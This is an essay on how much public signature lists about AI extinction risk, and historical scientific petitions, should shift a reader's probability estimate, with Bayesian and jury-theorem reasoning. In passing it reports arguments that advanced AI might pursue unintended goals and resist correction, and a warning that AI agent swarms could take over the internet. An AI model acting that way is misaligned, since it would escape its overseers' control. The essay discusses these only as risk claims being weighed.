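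Some of the same motives probably applied to the extinction statement. A researcher who cared mainly about regulation could have signed it because it would make politicians listen. Schneier's case shows that a signer could even overlook the word "extinction". But his is one documented case among hundreds of signers, whereas Struckman and Kupiec found a mismatch between the letter and the signer in nearly every interview. They finished their interviews before the extinction statement came out. Asking its signers the same questions would show whether Schneier was unusual.

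### Who gains from a warning

Some signers of the extinction statement stood to profit, which gave critics a different reason to doubt that they meant what they signed. Emily Bender told Vice that the statement looked like a "media stunt" that made AI seem far more powerful than it is and distracted people from harms such as surveillance and the theft of creative work. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, thought it let companies like OpenAI divert attention from whether their systems were legal and where they got their data. Douglas Rushkoff, in an essay that PopSci quoted, imagined the companies shouting "hold me back!" while they increased their control of the industry.

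These critics describe several motives. A company might exaggerate the danger to advertise its product, because a dangerous machine sounds powerful. It might want regulation that keeps out rivals, because a large company can afford licences and safety tests that a small one can't. Or it might prefer politicians to worry about the distant future instead of its current conduct. The week before he signed, Sam Altman had warned that OpenAI might "cease operations" in the European Union over a proposed law that would have made it publish summaries of the copyrighted material in its training data. His objection to that regulation fits the critics' suspicion, but a person can fear extinction and also sincerely dislike a copyright rule.

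The advertising theory doesn't easily explain who signed. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers' announcement, notes that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but "notably not Meta". Meta also sold itself as an AI company and had just as much reason to make AI sound powerful. The regulation theory explains Meta's absence better, because Meta let outsiders download its models, so strict licensing would probably have hurt it more than its rivals.

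A signer who had a motive to sign might have done so whatever he believed, so we can learn little about his beliefs from his signature, though the motive doesn't show that he was lying. For this reason, we can learn almost nothing about Altman's beliefs from his signature. Rushkoff stopped short of accusing the signers of bad faith, and wrote in an email to PopSci that most of them "mean well."

Advocates reply that many signers had no product to sell. Niekum and Bengio are professors, and Hinton had left Google before he signed. Professors may still benefit from a warning, because alarm brings attention and research money to their subject, but they don't own the companies whose products they would be advertising.

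Advocates can also point to the other side's interests. Yann LeCun worked at Meta for years while dismissing the risk. Marc Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. Andrew Ng published *Existential Risk?* through DeepLearning.AI, a company he founded that sells courses on building AI. Public fear of extinction could cost any of them money. Ng's doubts may well be sincere, but critics who discount Altman's warning because of his job have to apply the same standard to Ng's reassurance.

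### The employees' letter of July 2026

The best evidence of sincerity would be a warning from people who expect to lose by it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appears to be such a warning, because its signers work for the companies that would have to slow down. It had 1,134 signers on the day of its release, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and has since reached 1,171.

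The signers warn of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They want the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI systems, but they don't ask it to use those tools yet. Several news organisations reported a simpler demand. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), for example, reported that the signers had urged the government to slow AI down.

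That headline accurately describes the views of some signers, though not the text they signed. The organisers let signers add personal comments, and 76 of them (about 6%) did. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Christian Ryan of Anthropic used the word "existential", but about the liberties of the free world and the prosperity of everyone. Laura Weidinger of Google objected to a "mindless race" without assurances about safety, governance or the public interest. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the letter would create common knowledge that companies might need ways to coordinate, and wanted companies to start designing them voluntarily. The comments reveal far more about signers' beliefs than the signatures do, so organisers who want readers to know those beliefs should collect comments.

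The letter is weaker evidence of sacrifice by its signers than it looks. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Employees risk little by signing a letter their bosses have signed, and may even feel they ought to. The letter also starts from the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research, which an investor might take as good news. And because the tools would apply to every company, none would have to fall behind its rivals.

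Critics can therefore explain the letter with the same theories about hype and regulation. Still, it's hard to see why more than a thousand engineers and researchers would ask governments to prepare to slow down the work they do if hardly any of them thought it was dangerous. A few hundred could have signed to go along with colleagues. The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies fear losing control of AI, but, apart from a few comments like Gao's, it doesn't show how many fear extinction.

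### The mathematicians' letter to Paul Nurse

Two months later, on 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who were fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. They tried to remove the question of company motives in the second sentence of their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*: "None of us have any significant involvement with AI companies." They wanted the society to declare the pace of AI development an emergency, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026).

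The Oxford mathematician Ben Green (2026) announced the letter in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog. Green complained that people often responded to talk of the danger by asking whether it was "just hype from the AI companies". He wrote that mathematicians could see independently that the speed of development was very worrying.

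The signers had seen AI improve in their own work. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) quotes the letter's account of the previous three months, in which the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from "around the level of a strong student" to solving several open research problems. Few people are better able to judge that than fellows of the Royal Society who work on such problems. Their account is direct evidence that AI is improving quickly, and it comes from people the companies don't pay.

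A signature on the letter reveals less about the signer's views on extinction. The letter opens with "extreme concern" about the pace of AI and its implications "for humanity and civilisation", a phrase that covers human extinction along with many lesser disasters. Green's title includes "existential risk", but a mathematician could sign the opening sentence because she expected mass unemployment. She also can't infer whether AI would kill anyone from how well it proves theorems.

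People with no ties to AI companies can still have a stake in AI. It threatens to take over much of what research mathematicians do, and they would naturally find its progress alarming for that reason too. Green also helped to convene a conference on mathematics in the age of AI at the Royal Society six weeks after the letter, so at least one of the people behind the letter was concerned about both AI's effect on mathematics and the wider danger. The signers also may not have formed their views of the wider danger independently. Luckhurst notes that they wrote soon after people in the AI industry had publicly warned of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade.

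Times Higher Education counted almost 200 signers by the next day, and another 500 mathematicians eventually endorsed the letter through *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026), a separate page open to the whole profession. The sentence about AI companies was a promise by the original 42 signers, and an advocate who repeats it about all the later endorsers would need to check whether it holds for them.

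### Old signatures and missing ones

A signature records what someone was willing to endorse on the day they signed. The extinction statement came out less than three months after GPT-4. The signers have since had more than three years to become more or less worried, and the list doesn't show whether they have. Paul Christiano, for example, had become much more worried by September 2026. Others may have become less worried without announcing it. An advocate can cite the list to show that hundreds of experts endorsed the statement in 2023, but needs more recent evidence, such as Hinton's interview with the BBC, to show what they think now.

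A missing name is even harder to interpret, because the person may disagree with the text, never have seen it, dislike one phrase in it, work for an employer who would object, or refuse to sign petitions on principle. Yu-Ting Kuo, a former vice-president at Microsoft, didn't sign the pause letter, but he agreed with signers who wanted computer scientists to become more cautious. He told Struckman and Kupiec that he regretted releasing facial recognition software without foreseeing that governments would use it against their citizens.

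Tao, a fellow of the Royal Society, supported the letter to Nurse, but the organisers' rule excluded him from signing because he had collaborated with the AI industry. A reader who knew only the list might have concluded that the society's most famous mathematician was unconcerned. The day after that letter appeared, another leading mathematician, Timothy Gowers, explained at length why he hadn't signed a different one. His account, *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), also appeared on Tao's blog. Most people who don't sign a letter never publish their reasons.

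Hinton didn't sign the pause letter in March 2023, when he was still working for Google. Within about two months, he said publicly that he was worried about AI, so it would have been a mistake to infer from his missing signature that he wasn't.

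## How far a list should move a probability estimate

Suppose everyone on a list means exactly what the text says. A reader who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 1% may still wonder how far the names should move that figure. The organisers never offered their lists as an answer, but anyone who makes the probability claim on the strength of signatures needs one, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to get it. In its odds form, the rule is a multiplication:

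odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the list is if AI will cause human extinction than if it won't. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 1%, which means odds of 1 to 99. If the ratio is 2, the new odds are 2 to 99, or about 2%. If the list is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1%, however famous the signers are.

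A list should raise a reader's probability estimate only if it was more likely to appear in a world where the danger is real than in one where it isn't. That can be the case only if the danger leaves some trace that researchers can already notice, such as in how AI systems behave or how fast they improve.

### How many people did not sign

If an organiser collects 400 signatures in a field of 20,000 researchers, and every signer holds the view in the text, then at least 2% of the field holds it. At a true share of 5%, 1,000 researchers hold the view and the organiser has to get 40% of them to sign. At 50%, 10,000 hold it and the organiser needs only 4% of them. A determined organiser could manage either, so the list barely helps a reader tell 5% from 50%.

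A signature list lacks a denominator, the number of people who had the chance to sign. In its press release for the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety named the best-known signers but did not say how many people it had approached. A small random sample would be much more informative than a long list. Finding that ten out of twenty randomly chosen researchers held the view would be about 16 million times more probable if the true share were 50% than if it were 5%.

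The same problem makes the list weaker evidence about the risk itself. Suppose 30% of 20,000 researchers would be worried in a world heading for extinction, and 10% would be worried in a safe world, because some people worry about any powerful technology. There would then be 6,000 worried researchers in the dangerous world and 2,000 in the safe one, and either group is large enough to supply 400 signatures. If the organiser would succeed in collecting them 95% of the time in the dangerous world and 90% of the time in the safe one, the likelihood ratio is 1.06. A reader who started with a 1% estimate of extinction should end up barely above 1%.

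### Counting the laureates

In a small closed group, anyone can count the people who didn't sign. Five people have won the Turing Award for the two techniques behind most of today's AI: Hinton, Bengio and LeCun in 2018 for deep learning (neural networks with many layers), and Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton in 2024 for reinforcement learning. Hinton, Bengio and Barto signed the extinction statement, and LeCun and Sutton didn't. Barto was not yet a laureate when he signed, so the press release listed him as a textbook author.

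In October 2026 Hinton repeated to the Guardian his estimate of 10% to 20% for the next few decades, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). Bengio also remains worried, as the title of CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* shows. Since winning the award, Barto has publicly criticized companies for releasing software to millions of people without safeguards, so his signature is better evidence of his view on extinction than that criticism is. LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

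Sutton's view can't be counted as a simple yes or no. He told a forum in Beijing in June 2026 that he was not afraid of AI and that some groups were deliberately amplifying the fear, according to 新浪网's *关于AI未来，图灵奖得主萨顿与人文学者项飙的一场激辩* (2026). But in the same talk, he argued that AI will inevitably succeed humanity. He said that no country or philosophy can impose its view on all the others, and that someone will eventually work out how intelligence operates. He expects machines to then go well past the human level, and he said power and resources tend to flow to whoever is more intelligent.

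Many of the most worried researchers would accept nearly all of that. Sutton differs from them mainly in welcoming it, since he sees humans as helping to bring about a new stage of the universe. He belongs with LeCun among those who don't fear AI, but he may be the most convinced of the five that AI will take over from humans. This "succession" need not mean that anybody dies.

Three of the five people in this group signed, but that is little evidence about researchers in general. Even if the five were a random sample of the field, the true share of people willing to sign could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The share also depends on who is counted. Two of the three 2018 winners signed, as did one of the reinforcement learning pair. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer at Berkeley, has not won the award, and he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an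 interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. The journal *Science* once described him as the most influential computer scientist, and including him on that basis would make the count three out of six.

Because we know the size of this group of five, their signatures can rule out very low support among leading researchers, which signatures from 400 volunteers can't. If only 2% of leading researchers were willing to sign, the chance that at least three of these five would do so is about 1 in 13,000. However, that figure assumes the five decided independently.

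### Ten signatures or one signature ten times

Suppose a reader starts with a 1% estimate of human extinction from AI and treats each signature as twice as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. If ten signers reached their views independently, she can double her odds ten times, from 1:99 to 1,024:99, which raises her estimate to about 91%. If all ten are repeating one source, she can double her odds only once, which raises her estimate to about 2%.

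If each of 400 independent signatures doubled the odds of extinction, the final odds would be a 119-digit number to one. Nobody should be that sure of anything about the future, so either the signers are not independent or most of their signatures should raise the odds by much less than a factor of two.

The French mathematician Condorcet found the same effect of group size in 1785. His jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes as the first and simplest of its kind, concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. It assumes that each voter is more likely than not to be right and that the voters decide independently. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, in a group of 11 about 75%, and in a group of 101 about 98%. The figure approaches certainty as the group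 grows. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

The theorem doesn't apply to a signature list, because nobody held a vote. If silence counted as a vote against, the 400 signers in the hypothetical field would lose 19,600 to 400, and the theorem would imply that AI is safe, which is no more reasonable than the number with 119 digits.

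An actual ballot of experts would have problems too. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that there is a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. An AI researcher becomes competent by reading the same papers as her colleagues, training similar systems and hearing the same arguments at conferences. This shared background makes her more likely to be right, but also more likely to be wrong when her colleagues are.

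### Followers who would agree whatever the truth

Goldman worked out when a second opinion adds evidence to the first. Suppose Hinton believes that AI could cause extinction and a colleague agrees. A reader finds the combined likelihood ratio by multiplying Hinton's ratio by a second one, which is the probability that the colleague would agree with Hinton if he is right, divided by the probability that she would agree if he is wrong. A colleague who blindly follows Hinton would agree in both cases, so the second ratio is 1 and her opinion adds no evidence.

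A colleague's agreement with Hinton can add no evidence even if she doesn't follow him blindly. If she agrees with him 80% of the time when he is right and 80% of the time when he is wrong, the likelihood ratio is still 1. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Her agreement supports his view only if she is more likely to agree when he is right than when he is wrong. If she would agree 60% of the time when he is right and 50% when he is wrong, her agreement multiplies the odds that he is right by 1.2.

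The table applies this to ten signers, for a reader who starts at 1%. In the second row, each new signer contributes a factor of 1.2 even after the reader has accounted for the earlier signers.

| How the ten reached their view | Combined likelihood ratio | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All separately | 1,024 | 91% |
| One separately, and nine after partly checking the others' reasoning | 10.3 | 9% |
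| Five repeat one source and five repeat another | 4 | 4% |
| All repeat one source | 2 | 2% |

Goldman thought a second expert could be partly independent of the first in two ways. She might form her view without relying on the first expert, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Or she might listen to his reasons, look for objections he never considered, and agree only after answering them. Goldman rejected some philosophers' view that a layperson may assume experts are independent until she learns otherwise. He argued that people in one field often take their views from the same third party. He also noted that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a large group of dependent ones, so a longer list isn't always stronger evidence than a shorter one.

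Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument makes an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey took the objection further in 2013, arguing that dependent opinions usually add support. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains Lackey's argument with the example of a student who gets stuck in a logic exam and peeks at his neighbours' answers. Anna has one answer, Beth has another, and Chad has copied Beth, so there seems to be only one independent answer on each side.

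Lackey argues that what Chad's answer adds depends on how he copied Beth's. If he checked her working first, her answer has passed a check that Anna's hasn't. If he didn't check it but made sure that Beth was good at logic, his copying is still evidence that she is reliable. He adds nothing only if he copied without thinking, but then he is irrational, so he was never Beth's equal as a judge of the question.

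If a signer can't assess the case for AI risk and signs because she has good reason to trust Hinton, her signature is some evidence about his judgement but much weaker evidence about AI. The evidence about AI is weaker still for a reader who already knows how distinguished Hinton is.

Barnett defends a version of the traditional view with an example in which Dawn tells the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, while millions of other people do it by how chickens strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, everyone applies them without error, and everyone has equally good reason to trust their own. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. The millions are rational and don't copy one another, but an onlooker should still think the chicken is about equally likely to be male or female, because the disagreement is between two equally reliable methods.

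Barnett proposes replacing Goldman's test with one based on what an outsider could have predicted. If learning one person's opinion lets an outsider predict another's with certainty, the second opinion adds no evidence. For example, if a reader already knows that someone left a career to work full time on preventing extinction from AI, that person's signature adds almost no further evidence.

Many signers of the extinction statement rely on the same reasoning, that a system much more capable than humans might pursue goals nobody intended and resist correction. This reasoning is hard to apply, so agreement among several hundred qualified people who have examined it for themselves makes a simple blunder less likely. Their agreement does much less to reduce the chance of a mistake they all share.

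### How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

The two most famous signers, Hinton and Bengio, changed their minds within the same few months. When Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, he said in interviews that he had come to suspect digital systems might learn better than brains do, partly because many copies of one system can share whatever each has learned. That July, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him, and that he and Hinton had both revised their estimates of when AI might reach the human level, from decades or even centuries away to years or decades. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now ten or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026).

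Hinton and Bengio did not change their minds independently. Both were reacting to the same few chatbots, they had known each other for decades, and by July Bengio was citing Hinton's change of mind alongside his own. The arguments about unintended goals had circulated for years, and Russell had set them out in a 2019 book.

Both men used some independent judgment, though. Hinton's point about copies came from his own field, the study of how networks learn. LeCun saw the same chatbots, knew both men well and didn't change his mind, so nobody who heard Hinton's view in May 2023 could have been certain of Bengio's. By Barnett's test, Bengio's agreement therefore added something. A factor between 1 and Hinton's seems right for Bengio.

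Advocates who raise their estimate because some experts signed must also lower it because other informed experts, such as LeCun, refused. If each of the three laureates' signatures doubles the odds, and LeCun's and Sutton's refusals each halve them, the odds double overall, and a reader who started at 1% should move to about 2%.

Critics of the recent warnings also argue that the people who give them did not reach their views independently. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and said he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has focused heavily on risks from AI. Jordan told Cerf that young people at the AI companies live in a world where these conversations are commonplace, and compared them to the café crowd of 1920s Paris. If LeCun and Jordan are right, a reader should treat hundreds of worried employees as a handful of sources.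 That seems fair for people who joined a company because of the movement, or picked up its views there. It is less convincing for Hinton and Bengio, who had spent decades in the field before they started to worry. And because a movement can spread a correct idea as easily as a false one, its influence is a reason to give its members' agreement less weight, but not to think they're wrong.

Sceptics can share a source too. One of LeCun's arguments is that AI improves gradually, so a system able to dominate humanity can't suddenly appear (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). If a hundred engineers are unworried because they heard this from LeCun, their views together should count as about one opinion.

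### When the experts themselves say 5%

The calculation that led to 91% can also, oddly, put the reader's estimate far above the signers' own. If each of the ten signers, like the reader, started at 1% and found a different piece of evidence that doubled the odds, each would now put the risk at only 2%. The reader gets to 91% by combining ten pieces of evidence that no signer has put together.

Real AI researchers can pool their evidence themselves, since they read each other's papers and argue in public. If the combined evidence were that strong, they should have noticed and raised their own estimates to something like 91%. A few have, but the expert medians that AI Impacts cited were mostly 5% or lower. Someone who treats each signature as separate evidence and ends up far more worried than the typical expert has almost certainly counted the same evidence several times.

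It is safer to treat an expert's opinion as a probability than as a vote for "yes". Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) starts with a local weather forecaster. When she gives a 60% chance of rain, Elga adopts that probability. Likewise, a reader who defers completely to a group of experts who all put the risk of extinction at 5% should end up at 5%. That would make a reader who started at 1% more worried, and a reader who started at 24%, the average starting estimate in the AI Impacts poll, much less worried.

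When two experts give the same probability, a reader can be justified in adopting a different one. Weatherson's *Mixing Expert Opinion* (2021) shows that the right response depends on how the reader thinks the experts are related. Suppose two experts started at 1% and now both say 5%. If they looked at the same evidence, the reader should adopt 5%. If they looked at separate evidence, each has multiplied the odds by about 5.2, and a reader who combines the two should be at about 22%. If they had instead started at 20% and come down to 5% on separate evidence, the combined figure would be about 1%. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the general point in *Argument Screens Off Authority*: a person who would be 90% sure of something after learning one fact and 9% sure after learning another can't calculate from those two numbers how sure to be after learning both. Most of the evidence about AI is public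 and shared, so a reader should stay fairly close to the experts' figure.

The extinction statement doesn't give a probability that a reader could move her own estimate towards. Suppose she puts the risk at 5% and raises her estimate because hundreds of experts have signed. If most of them put the risk at 1%, she has moved her estimate in the wrong direction.

Hinton does give a figure, and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang attacked it in September 2026. Huang said it had no basis in science or research, and that a number doesn't become scientific because a scientist says it. Hinton answered in the Guardian interview that he wasn't predicting anything. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, and said nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of rolling over, 凤凰网 reported.

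Huang is right that Hinton has no method for producing the number, and Hinton more or less agreed when he told the BBC that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. But according to 凤凰网, he also said in that interview that it was silly to put the chance at only 1%, which requires some ability to estimate. The most charitable reading is that he trusts himself to tell a serious risk from a negligible one, but not 10% from 20%. If so, a reader who respects his judgement has good reason to raise an estimate of 0.01%, but hardly any reason to raise one from 5% to 10%.

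### Signatures that count for more

A signature is stronger evidence of worry when unworried people would be very unlikely to sign. If 60% of worried researchers and 30% of unworried ones would sign a popular statement at no personal risk, a signature doubles the odds that the signer is worried. If signing meant losing a job, perhaps 5% of the worried and 0.5% of the unworried would sign. The list would be much shorter, but each signature would multiply those odds by ten. A signer's sacrifice is only weak evidence that the worry is justified, because people also give up a great deal for mistaken beliefs.

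Outsiders also find it hard to tell how much someone gives up by issuing a warning. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic shortly before the company first sold shares to the public, which looks like a financial sacrifice. Jordan told Cerf that people who resign like this claim to be giving up money but already have their stock options, and that they know they will attract attention and get to feel virtuous. He was generalising, and gave no figures for Coxon. But he's right that resigning also has benefits, and that a reader has to subtract them from what the person gave up.

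A change of mind is informative because it is hard to predict. When someone who has warned about AI for twenty years signs another warning, a reader learns almost nothing, since that person would have signed it even if AI were safe. Hinton's and Bengio's reversals in 2023 were much better evidence than their signatures on later letters. Paul Christiano, once an optimist, announced his alarm in September 2026 together with a move to OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, as Semafor reported. His change of mind might be stronger evidence than a hundred signatures from people who have always been worried. But the denominator is missing here too, because newspapers have little reason to cover a researcher who used to be afraid of AI and has calmed down. The public record therefore probably exaggerates the overall shift towards alarm among experts.

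Private information is the one thing in a signature that a reader can't get from the published arguments. Staff at AI companies work with models before the public sees them and hear what their managers say in private. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private, according to 凤凰网. Even Marcus granted that Coxon, after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, is in a position to report such things. His report is decent evidence that insiders are worried. It is evidence of extinction risk only to the extent that their worry comes from something they have seen, and hundreds of employees who have all seen the same test results count as roughly one source.

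Insiders can make their private information more useful by attaching it to a claim that others can check. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, as Veiga (2026) reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. By September 2027, anyone will be able to see whether this has happened. Because his warning depended on what companies do, a year without a takeover wouldn't prove him wrong, but a takeover would be strong evidence that he had private information.

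## Signature lists in other scientific disputes and on the other side of this one

Scientists signed public statements long before anyone worried about AI, and later evidence has shown who was right in some of those disputes. A handful of famous cases show that a list can be wrong despite having many signatures, or mostly right with only a few. They can't show how often signers are right in general, because people remember the petitions that look foolish or prophetic and forget the rest.

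### Relativity, climate change and evolution

*A Hundred Authors Against Einstein* appeared in Leipzig in 1931, about twenty years after most theoretical physicists had accepted special relativity. According to Design World, the book named 121 opponents, but only 28 of them wrote for it. The editors took excerpts from the writing of another 19. The other 74 were listed only by name, and some of them had opposed the theory only for a time.

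The contributors included one physicist and three mathematicians, and many of their objections came from Kant's philosophy. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called the book "a magnificent collection of naive mistakes". Einstein reportedly said that if he were wrong, one author would have been enough.

Relativity's opponents outside the book included Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who both won the Nobel Prize in Physics and later joined the Nazi party. Einstein complained in 1920 that belief in the theory depended on a person's political party, as van Dongen (2011) recalls in *On Einstein's opponents, and other crackpots*. Someone judging the theory by prizes would have found laureates on both sides. Measurements settled the dispute, starting with how much the sun bends starlight.

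The Oregon Petition was much bigger, with more than 31,000 signers, about a hundred times as many as the extinction statement had on its first day. Arthur Robinson, who ran a small research institute in Oregon, circulated it in 1998 and again in 2007 to oppose the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Its signers agreed that there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that these emissions were causing catastrophic heating or would in the foreseeable future, and that extra carbon dioxide was good for plants and animals.

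Anyone with a science degree could sign, and pranksters briefly got the names of Charles Darwin and one of the Spice Girls onto the list. The organisers classed 39 of the 31,487 signers as climatologists, or about one in 800. Well over ten million Americans have science or engineering degrees, so the signers made up at most 0.3% of those eligible.

In 2001 Scientific American drew a random sample of 30 signers who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related science, and identified 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, but only one was an active climate researcher. Six said they would no longer sign, and three didn't remember the petition.

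The planet has since warmed by roughly 0.2°C a decade, much as climate scientists expected. The signers were right that extra carbon dioxide helps many plants grow. Their opposition to Kyoto was partly a judgement about costs, which temperature records can't disprove.

*A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism* is the closest parallel to the AI lists. The Discovery Institute, a think tank that promotes intelligent design (the idea that an intelligent cause shaped living things), published it in 2001 with about 100 names. The signers doubted that random mutation and natural selection could account for the complexity of life, and added that "careful examination of the evidence for Darwinian theory should be encouraged". By 2019 more than 1,000 people with doctorates had signed, according to the institute's *Skepticism About Darwinian Evolution Grows* (2019).

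The institute was answering a claim that "virtually every scientist in the world" believed in evolution, and it promised in its advertisements to rebut the idea that no reputable scientist was sceptical. It succeeded, because some scientists with real doctorates do doubt Darwin. In a profession of millions, an organiser can find a hundred people who hold almost any view, so the existence claim is easy to prove. The line about careful examination is a credibility claim, and it fails because biologists had been examining the evidence for well over a century and the signers offered them no new finding.

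Fewer than a fifth of the original signers were biologists. By 2007 the list had about 700 names. Roughly 105 of them were biologists in the United States, or 0.01% of the country's biological scientists. The wording also attracted people who accepted evolution. Several signers told interviewers that they believed living things share common ancestry, and a biologist who thinks chance matters as much as natural selection could honestly sign.

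Douglas Axe, a biologist quoted by the Discovery Institute, said that most scientists hide their doubts because of peer pressure. Dan Hendrycks explained the silence of worried AI researchers in much the same way. Supporters of any unpopular view can offer this explanation, so it needs separate evidence, such as an anonymous survey. When the Pew Research Center surveyed scientists in 2009, 97% said that humans and other living things had evolved.

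### Scientists named Steve

People often asked the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), a US nonprofit that defends the teaching of evolution, to compile a longer list in reply. It refused because it didn't want the public to think that "scientific issues are decided by who has the longer list of scientists", according to *Project Steve*, the parody list it started in 2003. Only scientists called Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie or Esteban, may sign the project's statement that the evidence for evolution is overwhelming. The choice of name honours the biologist Stephen Jay Gould.

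About 1% of Americans are named Steve or a variant of it, so each Steve on the list stands for about 100 scientists. The list reached 1,500 names in February 2025, and NCSE estimates in *Project Steve* (2025) that 150,000 qualified scientists would sign if people with any name could.

The Discovery Institute's list can be used to check this arithmetic. It had eight Steves in July 2007, which implies about 800 signers, and the actual number was about 700. Project Steve had just passed 800 Steves, so scientists named Steve who had signed for evolution outnumbered those who had signed against it by about a hundred to one. According to Scientific American, Eugenie Scott, then NCSE's director, wanted reporters to ask "How many Steves do you have?" when they came across a list of doubters.

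The Steves are also better qualified. NCSE's *Project Steve* (2016) reports that both Steves who had won a Nobel Prize in science signed, and that in a 2012 count almost 60% of the signers had a doctorate or a job in a field close to evolution.

The list of Steves still gives only a minimum number of supporters, because nobody knows how many Steves declined to sign. The hundred-to-one ratio also depends partly on how hard each side recruited. In 2005, the archaeologist R. Joe Brandon roughly tested this by collecting signatures for evolution through his website for four days. He got 7,733, while the Discovery Institute had collected 400 for its own list in four years, as Zimmer (2005) reported in *Now That's A Petition*.

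Someone could adapt this method to AI by approaching every AI researcher called Daniel and publishing how many signed, refused or didn't answer. Because a person's first name has little to do with their view of extinction risk, the results would give a rough estimate of the share of AI researchers who would sign, which none of the four main AI lists provides.

### Two warnings about nuclear weapons

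The philosopher Bertrand Russell released the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London on 9 July 1955. Nine of its eleven signers had already won Nobel Prizes, and Einstein had signed it days before he died that April. The signers warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". They also appealed to authority, reporting that "the men who know most are the most gloomy".

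Unlike the extinction statement, the manifesto described how extinction could happen. The signers feared that radioactive dust would spread over the world and kill most people slowly. They had good evidence that fallout could kill at a distance, because a year earlier an American test in the Pacific had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat far from the explosion. Later research suggests that fallout alone would be very unlikely to kill everyone.

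In the 1980s, scientists described how smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests, a danger the signers had not foreseen. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the resulting famine could kill more than five billion people after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. The signers seem to have been right that such a war could kill most of humanity, though largely for a reason they didn't give, and nobody knows whether it could kill everyone.

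They also urged governments to settle all their disputes peacefully. This advice combined a value judgement with a theory of how to avoid war, and many strategists have since argued that fear of the weapons kept the peace.

The chemist Linus Pauling, one of the eleven, later wrote a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. He gave it to the United Nations in January 1958 with the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists. They stated that every test spread radioactive material over the whole world, that the added radiation damaged people's health, and that more children would be born with serious defects.

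Researchers were able to check these claims. A project in St. Louis collected children's baby teeth and found that radioactive strontium had risen as testing increased. In 1997 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that the tests in Nevada might cause between 10,000 and 75,000 cases of thyroid cancer. The evidence for inherited defects is weaker. Radiation causes them in laboratory animals, but long-running studies of the children of atomic bomb survivors have found no clear increase.

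The physicist Edward Teller agreed that fallout existed but thought the danger was tiny compared with the military value of testing. Measurements of baby teeth could not settle how to weigh cancers against weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963. This shows that governments came to accept Pauling's policy, but not that all his factual claims were correct.

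### Rival lists on COVID-19

In October 2020, scientists signed two opposing statements on COVID-19 policy within two weeks. Professors from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford launched the Great Barrington Declaration on 4 October at a think tank in Massachusetts. They wanted people at low risk from COVID-19 to live normally and build up immunity through infection, while society protected the old and the sick. Other researchers replied in *The Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum, which called the plan "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence".

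The declaration's organisers eventually counted more than 900,000 signatures, about 16,000 of them from people who described themselves as medical or public health scientists. The memorandum had about 7,000, from scientists and health workers. But anyone could sign the declaration online, and one early signer gave the name "Dr Johnny Bananas".

Comparing eminence didn't help either. In 2022 John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor and prominent critic of lockdowns, compared the leading signers and found many highly cited scientists on both sides.

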